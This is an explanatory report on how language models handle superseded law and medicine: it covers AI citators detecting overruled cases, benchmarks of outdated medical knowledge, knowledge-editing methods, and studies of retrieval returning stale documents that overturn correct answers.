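Several companies now use language models to do some or all of the editors' work. Filevine's chief executive told Ambrogi that the company's citator performs at least as well as Shepard's and KeyCite, but there appears to be no independent test of this claim. Others are keeping people involved. Legora, a Swedish legal AI company, is hiring a team of attorney-editors as it plans what Law360's *Legora Plans 'Full Ontology Of Law And AI-Native Citator'* describes as an AI-native citator.

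The legal AI company Paxton reported 94% accuracy for a citator with no human editors, according to LawSites' *New Citators from vLex and Paxton Underscore That They Are the Holy* (2024). Paxton tested it on 2,400 examples from a research data set called CaseHOLD. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, point out that this kind of test only requires the software to decide whether a single sentence shows an overruling. A working citator also has to find that sentence and recognise a dozen or more other treatments.

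### Can a language model recognise an overruling?

The Free Law Project first tested whether a model could identify when one Supreme Court opinion overrules another. It took 149 overruled decisions from a list on Congress.gov and added a random sample of other opinions, for a total of about 1,000 records. Eyecite found each citation, and the model received the six sentences on either side of it. The prompt also included the type of opinion, a definition of overruling and an instruction to reason step by step.

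Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at catching overrulings. It was the only model that found more than 90% of them (its recall) while keeping its F1 score, which combines recall with precision, above 80%. Precision is the share of a model's warnings that are correct, and only Mistral Large's was above 80%. Given these thresholds, between a fifth and a third of Claude's warnings must have been false.

The test had roughly 15 overruled decisions for every 100 others. Overruled decisions are much rarer among ordinary citations, as rare as dangerous orders are among prescriptions. If a model caught 90% of overrulings and wrongly flagged 4% of other citations, a far larger share of its warnings would be false in ordinary use than on the test.

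| Invented example | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 overrulings among 115 citations | 13.5 | 4 | 77% |
| 100 overrulings among 100,000 citations | 90 | 3,996 | 2% |

The model is equally good in both rows, but in the second row a person or another program would have to check its warnings before they reached lawyers.

The models in that experiment, which also included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were already ageing when Gao described it in 2025. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested newer models on a harder version of the task. They used 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases, including only those in which a majority in the later case explicitly stated that it was overruling the earlier one. The models received the full text of each later decision, and the median length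 was more than 17,000 words.

The researchers asked three questions about each pair. The first was which case or cases the later decision overruled. For the second, they named the earlier case and asked whether the later decision had overruled it, so the right answer was always yes. For the third, they reversed the two and asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, which is impossible.

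| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the impossible claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 1% | 97% |

Some wrong answers to the first question were incomplete. For *Payne*, one model named *Gathers* but not *Booth*. Other answers named a case that the opinion mentioned but didn't overrule, or one that it didn't mention. One model said that a 1914 decision had overruled a case from 1925.

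Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models use shallow logic instead of understanding the opinions. The second column is odd, though, because Gemini 2.5 Pro named the overruled case without help 73% of the time but confirmed the overruling only 42% of the time when the question supplied the name. It answered "unknown" for 131 pairs, which looks more like excessive caution about one form of question than a failure to understand the text. GPT-5 answered "unknown" only three times but wrongly denied 55 overrulings, which is worse for a lawyer, who would at least look further after an "unknown".

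The third column is not very informative, since a model that answered "false" to everything would score 100%. Scores in the first column may be slightly inflated, because the models could have learned about famous overrulings in training.

The models did worse on older opinions. GPT-5 named every overruled case in 82% of pairs from 1954 onwards, 54% from 1882 to 1953, and 35% before that. The oldest group has only 17 pairs, so its figure is imprecise, but Gemini 2.5 Pro also did worst on that group. A citator has to cover these older opinions because American courts still cite them.

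### Milder kinds of negative treatment

Overruling is the easiest treatment to define. Demir and Canbaz tested models on the others, using relationships Hellyer had annotated. They removed those on which experts might reasonably disagree, which left 329, and found the later opinion on CourtListener for 239 of these. The models chose one of five broad labels, such as "invalidated" or "limited or distinguished", or one of more than a dozen finer ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched any label Hellyer had accepted.

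Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on the broad labels (79.1%) and GPT-5-mini on the fine ones (67.7%). Gemini 2.5 Pro and the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 did worse on both. Showing the models three worked examples helped in some cases and hurt in others.

These scores are less impressive than they seem, because the data set is lopsided. "Limited or distinguished" was an acceptable answer for 156 of the 239 relationships, so a program that always gave that answer would score 65%. One that always answered "distinguished by" on the fine labels would score 55%. The best models beat these programs by about 14 and 13 percentage points, respectively.

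The "invalidated" category matters most to lawyers. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed nine of the 30 relationships in which the later opinion showed that the earlier case was no longer valid. It was also poor at recognising harmless citations, correctly classifying only five of the ten neutral relationships, most of which a commercial citator had flagged by mistake.

Some mistakes are worse than others, so Demir and Canbaz also ranked the five labels from 1 (neutral) to 5 (invalidated) and measured how far each answer was from the correct one. Calling an invalidated case neutral is an error of four points, while calling it criticised is an error of one. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest average error, at 0.39 points. A model can still have a low average error if it gives a few disastrous answers among many correct ones.

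A model can mistake a court's rejection of an argument about a precedent for a limit on the precedent itself. In one case, the court corrected a claimant who had read *Kail v. Heckler* too broadly, and the model wrongly concluded that the court had limited *Kail*.

The 79% and Hellyer's 33% failure rate for Shepard's don show that the model is better, because Shepard's had to find each citation among all published opinions, whereas the researchers told the model which two cases to compare. It's also unclear whether the model had to find the relevant passages itself. Demir and Canbaz write in one place that it received only the paragraphs that discuss the earlier case, and in another that it received the full opinion.

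None of these three experiments tested the models in use in December 2026, and there seem to be no newer published results on the same data. Current models would probably do considerably better. On 1 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* with 88.56%, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. But LegalBench covers many kinds of legal reasoning, and its overall score doesn't measure how often a model would miss an overruled case.

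### Invented cases and overruled ones

A lawyer who relies on AI can end up citing a case that doesn't exist or a real one that is no longer good law. Courts have mostly dealt with the first problem. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief citing cases ChatGPT had made up. Since then, courts around the world have issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI, according to researcher Damien Charlotin's database, cited in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). More than 800 of them involve licensed lawyers.

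Software can easily catch invented cases. CourtListener's Citation Lookup compares a citation with more than 18 million others, and a made-up one usually has no match. *Casey* is real, so it would pass this check. Lawyers need a citator to find out that it has been overruled, and they still have to read valid cases carefully to see whether they support the argument.

Nobody seems to keep a database like Charlotin's for overruled cases, so it's unclear how often AI leads lawyers to cite them in court.

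### The answer that relied on *Casey*

Stanford researchers found an error of this kind in a product from LexisNexis, which owns Shepard's. In *Hallucination-Free?* (preprint 2024, journal version 2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put more than 200 questions to GPT-4 and to three legal research tools that searched their publishers' legal databases before answering. When asked about the constitutional standard for abortion regulations, Lexis+ AI gave the undue burden test from *Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in *Dobbs* two years earlier. Under *Dobbs*, a court asks only whether the legislature had a rational basis for the law.

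LexisNexis almost certainly had the right status for *Casey* in its own citator, so anyone who looked the case up there would have seen a warning, but the AI's answer didn't reflect that status. A company can therefore have an accurate record of a case's status and still sell a product that gives outdated law.

The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. By that definition, the three commercial tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, and GPT-4 did so more often. These figures cover every kind of error, so they don't show how often the tools relied on overruled cases. They also describe products from 2024, which their makers have since changed.

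Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, published a more favourable comparison in October 2025. It gave about 200 legal research questions to ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Scores depended partly on whether answers cited relevant and valid sources. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, while lawyers working without AI scored 69%, which shows that people make many mistakes in legal research too. LexisNexis and Westlaw didn't take part, so the results can't show whether the tools in the Stanford study had improved.

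The problem persisted in November 2026. Hicks describes new research by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes wrote briefs relying on decisions that courts had set aside. In part of that test, the models could search CourtListener for real opinions, but CourtListener doesn't yet have a citator to show which ones still stand.

### The wait for a free citator

Free Law Project promised in *Our 2025 Director's Letter* (2025) to complete and launch an AI citator in 2026. On 17 November 2026, Hicks, writing for the organisation, said the citator was still under construction and told readers to use a commercial one in the meantime.

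Commercial citators keep their data private, so to create a reliable test, the project recruited volunteer law librarians, lawyers and court clerks to read opinions and label the negative treatments. At least two people review each citation, and a third decides if they disagree. By the end of September 2025, close to 4,000 citations from nearly 100 Supreme Court cases had final labels, and work on lower federal courts and state courts had begun.

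The labels include "ambiguous", for citations on which the experts can't agree. The citator will be able to return "unverifiable" when the model's confidence is low or no solid evidence supports its prediction. That should reduce false warnings, but users will have to check some cases by hand.

Free Law Project's *CourtListener Librarian Guide* lists two free features that, for now, do part of a citator's job. Citation search finds the later opinions that cite a case and can filter them by court and date. Citation alerts notify a user when a new opinion cites the case. Neither shows whether a later court approved of the case or overruled it, so the user has to read the opinions to find out.

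## What language models retain from training

A language model that answers without searching relies on what it learned in training. Researchers have tested how often this leads to outdated answers. They have mainly used medical guidelines and research reviews, because they can compare successive versions of the same document.

### Why older positions outweigh newer ones

Suppose a body of training text contains 6,000 statements that a drug is approved, written over six years, and 300 that its maker has withdrawn it (these figures are invented). Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty for poor predictions. If a share p of the statements describe the drug as withdrawn, and the model gives that description a probability q, the average penalty is:

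−p × log(q) − (1 − p) × log(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest when q equals p. Here p is 300 ÷ 6,300, so a model that had learned nothing else about the drug would describe it as withdrawn about 5% of the time. Even if people wrote 300 statements that the drug was withdrawn every year and nobody repeated the old position, it would take about 20 years for these statements to equal the old ones in number.

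Real models do better than this because they also learn from context, such as a date or the words "formerly approved". Developers can also give recent or authoritative pages more weight. But the amount of text about a withdrawal varies widely. Rofecoxib (Vioxx), a painkiller that left the market in 2004 because of heart risks, is now best known for its withdrawal, so most of what people write about it correctly describes it as withdrawn. Tazemetostat was never as famous, and people have less reason to write about it now that US doctors can't prescribe it.

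### Medical questions whose answers changed

In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) built a test called MedChangeQA from Cochrane reviews, which combine the evidence on a medical question and are often updated. One review covers the use of long-term antibiotics to prevent repeated urinary infections in children. Its 2011 edition called for better studies, while its 2019 edition concluded that antibiotics may help, though perhaps only a little. The team collected 16,501 reviews and made the test from the 512 questions whose verdict had changed between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information".

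Eight models answered the questions without searching. They gave the outdated verdict between 32% (OLMo 2) and 41% (DeepSeek-V3) of the time, with GPT-4o at 39%. Guessing among the three possible verdicts, with no medical knowledge, would produce similar results.

| How the program answers | Matches the outdated verdict | Matches the current verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 33% | 33% |
| Always "supported" | 30% | 43% |
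| Always "refuted" | 24% | 26% |
| Always "not enough information" | 46% | 31% |

MedChangeQA shows that the tested models could not reliably give the current verdict. Their F1 scores on the current verdicts ranged from 26% to 35%, and random guessing would score about 33%. However, the results are weak evidence that the models had memorised the old verdicts. The most common old verdict was "not enough information", so a model that was merely cautious would also look outdated.

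The full set of reviews offers better evidence. Five models' average score was lower on reviews from every year after 2016 than on those from any year before it. The models' knowledge cutoffs were all in 2023, so they can't explain a decline that began years earlier. But newer reviews may also address harder questions, which could contribute to the decline.

Vladika and colleagues also counted how often each review's title appears in Dolma, the public collection of text used to train OLMo 2. Older reviews appeared more often, which is consistent with the frequency explanation. But OLMo 2 is not a good example of the problem, because it gave the fewest outdated verdicts of the eight models and scored slightly better on the current verdicts than on the old ones.

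Five models were also tested with a simple form of retrieval, in which they received the abstract of the first result from a search of PubMed, a database of medical papers, for each question. Their F1 scores rose by 3 to 16 points, but the best reached only about 42%. The first result isn't necessarily the latest review, so a better search would probably help more. The newest of the eight models dates from January 2025, and there seem to be no published MedChangeQA results for later ones.

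### Successive versions of a guideline

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduced TempoMed-Bench, which uses clinical guidelines instead. The team used language models to find 721 differences between current guidelines and earlier ones from the same organisations, and to turn each difference into a multiple-choice question. The options are the current advice, the outdated advice, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". Each model tested answered every question three times, with the options in a different order each time.

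| Model | Current advice | Outdated advice | Other wrong answers | "I don't know" | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 9.1% |
| MedGemma-27B | 53.7% | 15.6% | 6.3% | 24.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.6% | 27.1% | 15.6% | 3.6% | 0.1% |

When GPT-5 chose a wrong treatment or recommendation, it picked the outdated one 84% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Part of the difference may be because real former advice is more convincing than an invented alternative, but the 84% figure is still much better evidence of outdated knowledge than the MedChangeQA percentages. GPT-4o's figure for outdated advice is low mostly because it often declined to answer.

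GPT-5's answers still favored current advice by almost five to one. But older positions are most likely to dominate soon after a change, and some of the "current" guidelines date from as early as 2008, so people had been repeating their advice for years before OpenAI trained GPT-5. The questions also state the year of the current guideline, a clue that a patient's question would rarely include.

The results by year support this. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at each model's knowledge cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training text. A model with a stated cutoff of June may therefore not have properly learned a change made in March.

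Models also correctly answered some questions about guidelines published after their cutoffs. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, and others may have been based on trials published before the guidelines that adopted their results. A drug's withdrawal can be harder to predict, even for a model that can describe the drug's risks.

#### Questions about the past

The researchers then changed the year in each question to that of the older guideline, which made the older advice correct. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level on current advice, depending on the model. GPT-5 answered 37.7% of these questions correctly. A lawyer reviewing a doctor's past decision could therefore get today's standard instead of the one that applied then, even from a model that usually answers current questions correctly.

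In another experiment, the team tested whether models knew when advice had changed. For each pair of guidelines, it asked about the old and new statements for every year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old statement to the new one at the right time for only 3.6% of the pairs, which fits two out of 55. The test is demanding because each pair requires 54 correct answers. A model that got each answer right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 54 right for only 6% of pairs. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on a model's memory of when a rule was valid.

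#### Results with search tools

Search tools helped less than one might expect. Guan's team gave GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 ToolUniverse and Biomni, two packages of research tools that can look up medical papers.

| Model and tools | Current advice | Older advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1% | 27.4% |
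| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |

GPT-5's score without tools is higher here than the 70.7% in the earlier table. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but excluding invalid and "I don't know" answers gives almost exactly the higher figures for both models. In one failure the team examined, the software found the right guideline but also documents that conflicted with it.

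GPT-5 was the newest commercial model in the study. There seem to be no published TempoMed-Bench results for the models in use in December 2026. Those models probably have more recent medical knowledge and use search tools better.

### Accepting both the old advice and the new

A model can retain the current advice and still fail to reject the advice it replaced. In *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 195 recommendations from HIV and diabetes guidelines and wrote a contradictory "outdated" version of each. They used these to create 4,290 patient scenarios and asked seven models whether the advice was appropriate.

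GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the outdated versions. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 92% and 28%. Ministral-8B, a much smaller model, rejected 80% of the outdated versions. GPT-4o had the best overall score, at 65%, while a program that approved everything would score 50%.

The researchers invented the old versions, so the models had not learned them from real superseded guidelines. The results therefore reflect a tendency to agree with plausible advice more than they reflect memory. That tendency matters because a doctor may ask a model to confirm a plan that was correct two years ago. All seven models now have successors, and there seem to be no published results for the successors on this test.

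### Why safety limits are harder to learn than benefits

Models may also learn less about a drug's dangers than about its uses, because people write less about the dangers. In *LABEL*, a study from November, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) compared how texts cover the uses and dangers of 574 drugs. For each drug, they sampled three diseases it treats and three conditions in which patients should not take it, then checked whether various texts named them. Comparing uses and dangers for the same drug prevents famous drugs, which have longer articles, from distorting the result.

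| Text | Uses named | Contraindications named |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.3% | 9.8% |
| PubMed abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% |
| Wikipedia and PubMed together | 29.0% | 15.9% |
| Full FDA labels (472 of the drugs) | 23.7% | 22.9% |

All the percentages are low, partly because the database behind the study lists very specific conditions, while a text may name only the general disease. FDA labels covered uses and contraindications about equally, but only when the researchers searched the whole label. The "Contraindications" section named just 2.6% of the contraindications, because many others were in sections such as the warnings. A developer who indexed only that section would miss most of the contraindications on the label.

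Five sizes of Qwen2.5 answered multiple-choice questions about drugs' uses and contraindications, where guessing would score 20%. Accuracy on uses rose from 31.5% for the smallest model to 49.8% for the largest. Accuracy on contraindications rose by only five percentage points and never exceeded 27.2%. Two other small models, OLMo-2-7B and Granite-3.1-8B, showed a similar gap on a harder set of questions.

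The models could use safety information when they were given it. A passage that named the relevant condition raised accuracy by 14.2 points for contraindications and 11.1 points for uses. Replacing the general passage with one from the FDA label raised accuracy from 40.0% to 55.8% when the label named the contraindication, but lowered it by about five points when the label didn't.

Rayeed and colleagues stress that they found a correlation and did not trace the models' answers to their training data. Frequency also can't be the whole explanation, because even for facts that Wikipedia mentions, the largest Qwen2.5 model answered 84% of questions about uses correctly but only 40% of those about contraindications. Wikipedia articles tend to put uses at the start and warnings in long lists, which may contribute to the gap. The largest model had 14 billion parameters (weights), so the size of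 the gap in today's leading commercial models is unknown.

A new warning is at a disadvantage both because it is recent and because it usually adds a safety limit, a kind of fact that general prose tends to omit. Reference works can also be slow to add it. Rayeed's team cites research by Hwang, Bourgeois and Seeger, who found that more than a third of Wikipedia's drug articles were not updated within a year of an FDA safety warning.

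### A test with withdrawn drugs

Guidelines and research reviews are only proxies for regulatory status. At least one test asks about specific withdrawn drugs, but its design makes the results hard to interpret. For *Trust but Verify* (2026), Osama, Amjad and colleagues wrote 103 multiple-choice questions whose expected answer is a drug that regulators have withdrawn, banned or given a boxed warning, and tested two sizes of GPT-OSS, two of Llama 3, and Falcon-3-7B on them.

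The models chose the expected drug on 77% to 97% of the questions. The paper's headline error rate is higher, at 90% to 99%, apparently because it also counts other definite answers. The error rate fell to 36% to 41% with an added step that searched the web for the drug's status.

But the original questions gave the models little chance to answer safely. One asks for a particular type of anti-inflammatory drug for osteoarthritis and offers rofecoxib, a diabetes drug, a cholesterol drug and an antibiotic. The instructions were to explain why the correct option was correct and end with its letter. A model that had retained the fact that rofecoxib was withdrawn might still choose it as the only option that fits the description. The set also includes drugs that doctors still prescribe, such as the sleeping pill zolpidem, so choosing one isn't necessarily an error.

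Osama and colleagues also give individual examples from newer commercial models with web search. GPT-5.3 acknowledged that rofecoxib had been withdrawn but still chose it. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose bromfenac as an oral painkiller, though it noted that the drug is now mainly known in another form. These examples show that the error can happen, but not how often it does.

Questions that ask directly about a withdrawal are much easier to answer. In Waikar, Bhat and Ramanathan's *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) for Evaluating Regulatory Compliance of Drug Information* (2026), a system based on GPT-4o correctly explained why rofecoxib and two other well-known drugs were withdrawn. But the system could consult outside documents, and the question implied that the drugs had been withdrawn, a hint that a doctor asking for a treatment doesn't give.

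A better test would include a suitable approved treatment among the options and allow the model to reject them all. It would cover both obscure and well-known drugs, and withdrawals from before and after each model's training cutoff. It would also include similar drugs still on sale, to catch models that call everything withdrawn. Finding enough cases would take work, since *US postmarketed drug removals* reports that there was no complete, up-to-date overview of drugs removed from the US market.

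Until someone runs such a test, guideline questions are the best available way to measure outdated medical knowledge, but they can't show how often a current model would recommend a drug withdrawn last month.

### Three ways to change what a model has learned

Developers can change a model's weights by retraining, fine-tuning or knowledge editing.

| Method | What changes | Who can do it | Main weakness for regulatory status |
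|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Most or all weights, using a large new body of text | Usually the developer | It is slow, and the old statements usually remain in the text |
| Fine-tuning | Some or all weights, using a small set of examples | The developer, or anyone with access to the weights | The model may learn an answer without its consequences |
| Knowledge editing | A few chosen weights | Anyone with access to the weights | Related answers may still reflect the old fact |

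Retraining updates many facts at once. But if the new training text includes six years of articles calling tazemetostat approved, the model still has to learn which statement is current. The problem also affects research findings. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct confidently repeating a claim without accounting for later corrections.

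In fine-tuning, developers continue training an existing model on selected examples. Wu's team used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. This reduced how often Llama-3-8B endorsed contradictory advice only slightly, from 45% to 43%. Combining fine-tuning with retrieval reduced that rate to 26%, and reduced Ministral-8B's from 34% to 10%. The fine-tuning seems to have covered the same recommendations as the test, so these gains may not extend to other advice.

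Knowledge editing changes a stored fact directly. One well-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats part of the network as a table of associations. Suppose the input k represents a drug's name, W is the table of weights, and v is the output that would lead the model to describe the drug as withdrawn. A simplified version of the edit is:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ ÷ (kᵀk)

The new table W′ maps k to v. For any other input x, the output changes in proportion to kᵀx, a measure of how much x overlaps with k. An edit for one drug can therefore change the output for another drug that the network represents in a similar way. It can also fail to change the answer to a question that identifies the right drug differently, such as by describing how the drug works.

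### Whether an edited fact carries over

A doctor rarely asks only for the fact that changed. Suppose the recommended treatment for a disease changes from drug A to drug B, and a developer edits the model to reflect this. A doctor then asks which blood test a patient on the recommended treatment needs. The model has to combine the new fact, that the treatment is drug B, with an old one, the test for drug B. If the edit doesn't affect the model's answers to such related questions, it may name the test for drug A.

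*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (November 2026) measured this difference using general knowledge. After ordinary fine-tuning, models answered two-step questions correctly 81% to 89% of the time when the new fact was the final answer. When the new fact came first and the model had to combine it with an older one, accuracy was about 30% on all three models tested. The editing method CaKE did no better. The paper's own method, LEGIBLE, did better than the original models did on the same questions with the original facts. This result is promising, but the test did not involve drug status or law.

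*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) gives one reason edited models fail on questions that take more than one step. A network processes a question in layers, and the fact needed for the second step may be in an earlier layer than the edited fact. If so, the network has already passed that layer by the time it retrieves the edited fact. Copying the edit into several layers raised accuracy by 15.5 percentage points, an increase of 96%. This implies that accuracy rose from about 16% to 32%, so most answers were still wrong. The copies also made the model's writing less natural and the edit less specific.

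Language models can have trouble storing new facts about long or unusual names, which they break into several tokens, the pieces of text they process. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), an editing method called MEMIT often failed to store the new fact when a name had more than one token, as most drug names probably do. A corrected version failed less often. Among facts that both versions stored, the two diffusion models tested drew the right logical conclusions only 33% and 50% of the time. Those figures are very rough because they come from nine and eight facts, and diffusion models generate text differently from most chatbots.

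### Why none of these methods works within hours

On the day Ipsen announced that it was withdrawing tazemetostat, it asked pharmacies to stop dispensing the drug. A developer could compute an edit to a model that quickly, but would then have to check that the model answered correctly when the question was reworded, applied the new status to related questions and still answered correctly about other drugs. The developer would also have to replace every copy in use, and a hospital that tests each version before installing it would add further delay.

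Hospitals often can't make the change themselves. Wu and colleagues couldn't apply their fine-tuning method to every model because they lacked access to the weights of commercial ones. A hospital using such a model has to wait for the developer to correct it, even if a pharmacist knows exactly what is wrong.

The number of changes is also a problem. The FDA's label-change database alone averaged about 59 updates a month in the year before it stalled in 2025. A weekly round of edits would have to include about 14 of them, plus changes from other countries and courts. Each round would need fresh tests, because a new edit could interfere with earlier ones.

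Many changes also come with conditions. An edit that stored only "avacopan is suspended" could lead a model to advise existing UK patients, who can take it until March 2027, to stop. If the edit stored the full rule, the model would still have to apply the right date and patient group, and GPT-5's results on TempoMed-Bench suggest that dates are a particular weakness.

A model's weights hold no dated entry for a drug, so a pharmacist can check an update only by asking the model questions. A correct answer to one question doesn't guarantee a correct answer to the next.

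## What happens when a model retrieves an out-of-date document

A developer who can't correct a model's weights within hours can still add a new document to the collection the model searches. But the old documents usually stay there, and the search may return one of them instead. A model that would have answered correctly from its training may then repeat the outdated information.

### How a search ranks documents

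Retrieval software mostly uses two methods. Keyword search scores a document by how many of the question's words it contains and gives more weight to rare words, such as the name of a drug. Dense retrieval uses a small language model, called an encoder, to turn the question and every document into lists of numbers called embeddings. Texts about similar subjects get similar lists. The software then ranks the documents by their similarity to the question:

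similarity = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

q is the embedding of the question and d is the embedding of the document. To calculate q · d, we multiply the matching numbers in the two lists and add up the products. |q| and |d| are the lengths of the two lists when treated as arrows in space. The result is close to 1 when the two texts cover the same subject in similar terms.

This formula doesn't account for whether the document still applies. Both methods ignore time, as *Re3* (2025) points out, and *TEMPS* (2026) adds that common encoders aren't trained to distinguish between dates. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". The two versions are almost equally similar to a question about the policy, so the old one can easily rank first.

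A document that replaces an outdated one may rank much lower in a search if it uses different words. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) describes an engineer who asks whether a security flaw in lodash, a software library, is still unpatched. The original report of the flaw matches the question closely, but the note announcing the fix describes a new release and ranks 420th out of 2,300 documents. If the search returns only five documents, the model does not receive the note.

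Bacellar's remedy is a second lookup. The system identifies the drug, court case or software package in the first results, then retrieves newer documents about it, even if they match the question poorly. In tests, Bacellar counted a search as successful if the top five results supported the right answer and included a replacement for any superseded document among them.

| Collection | Dense retrieval alone | With the second lookup |
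|---|---|---|
| Software security notices | 27% | 98% |
| Overruled US Supreme Court decisions | 17% | 93% |
| FDA drug records | 6% | 77% |

The drug result is lower because, for about 23% of the questions, the identifier matched more than one chain of documents. Bacellar also treats a recall as superseding a drug's approval. Recalling one batch leaves the approval in place, so software that applied this rule literally would report approved medicines as unapproved.

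### When an outdated document overturns a correct answer

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, September 2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer after receiving an outdated document. This can happen without anyone tampering with the document, which was accurate when it was written.

The team collected 317 reversals from dated official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in online platform policies. One medical reversal concerns beta-blockers, which were once routinely recommended after a heart attack even for patients whose hearts still pumped normally. Each reversal has a question, a current answer and an outdated one.

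The models first answered each question without a document. The team kept the questions that a model got right and asked them again with an outdated document in the prompt. The poisoning rate is:

correct answers that became wrong with the outdated document ÷ answers that were correct without it

This definition excludes questions that a model would have got wrong anyway. The medical reversals, most of which were recent, included many such questions. Without a document, GPT-4o correctly answered 76% of the medical reversal questions and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 87%, while both scored 100% on a separate set of 33 older reversals.

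In the most neutral version of the test, the prompt described the document only as retrieved documentation from a particular year. On medical questions, the document overturned 16 of 53 correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B (30%) and 19 of 51 from Qwen2.5-7B (37%). When the prompt also included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. In each model, 19 more answers became wrong and none improved.

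When the models were not instructed to follow the document, describing it as "most current" raised Qwen's rate from 37% to 61% but had no clear effect on Llama. The description had no detectable effect on either model when the instruction was included.

The next table gives the poisoning rates in all four fields. The prompt for the Qwen and Llama models described the document as the most current and told them to follow it. GPT-5.5 probably received the same wording.

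| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 26% | 11% | 13% |

Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions in every field correctly, but it changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers when given one outdated document. Its results in the other fields are much less certain because they come from 46 questions on law, 18 on software and 15 on platform policy. It's unclear why outdated documents changed a much higher share of medical answers. Larger models were not consistently safer.

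A model that gives the old answer under these conditions is partly following the prompt, which was wrong about the document. But developers do write such instructions, often to stop models from inventing facts. The neutral wording is a better test of a model's own judgement. Under that wording, the smaller Qwen model's poisoning rate outside medicine ranged from 29% to 44% depending on the field, and the smaller Llama model's ranged from 15% to 17%.

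Ahmed and colleagues also replaced each outdated medical document with a current one, keeping the instruction to follow it. Six Qwen and Llama models then each gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 questions. The current documents corrected 97% to 100% of the answers the models had got wrong without them, and made none of the correct answers wrong. Adding a document to the prompt therefore doesn't by itself explain the errors that outdated documents caused. The models followed almost all of the current documents and most of the outdated ones.

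Asking a model whether a document is out of date may not help. In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. When it had to answer the questions and follow the document, it still got 35 of 53 wrong. Qwen2.5-7B labelled most of the outdated recommendations "uncertain" and only one "superseded".

Each test document had only a short heading with a year, followed by the recommended action, whereas a real guideline includes its scope, its reasons and often a notice that a newer edition exists. The model also received no current document to compare with the old one. An automatic judge classified the answers and agreed with human reviewers on 92.5% of 200 sampled answers. Answers that the judge didn't classify as current counted as poisoned, even if they were only unclear.

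The results show that one outdated statement can make a model change a correct answer, but not how often this happens in a hospital or law firm. There seem to be no published results on this test for models newer than GPT-5.5.

### Dates and the end of validity

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether a document's date is enough to prevent the problem. They chose 50 reversals for which official sources showed exactly when the old recommendation stopped applying. Each model received the same old document and question twice, and only the date on which it had to answer differed. One date fell before the change and the other after it.

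The team measured how much the later date changed the answers:

gap = share of old answers while the document applied − share of old answers after it had stopped applying

The gap is zero for a model that follows the document regardless of the date, and 100 percentage points for one that always switches at the right time. Two other versions of the prompt also stated when the document stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

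| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 points | 18 points | 42 points |
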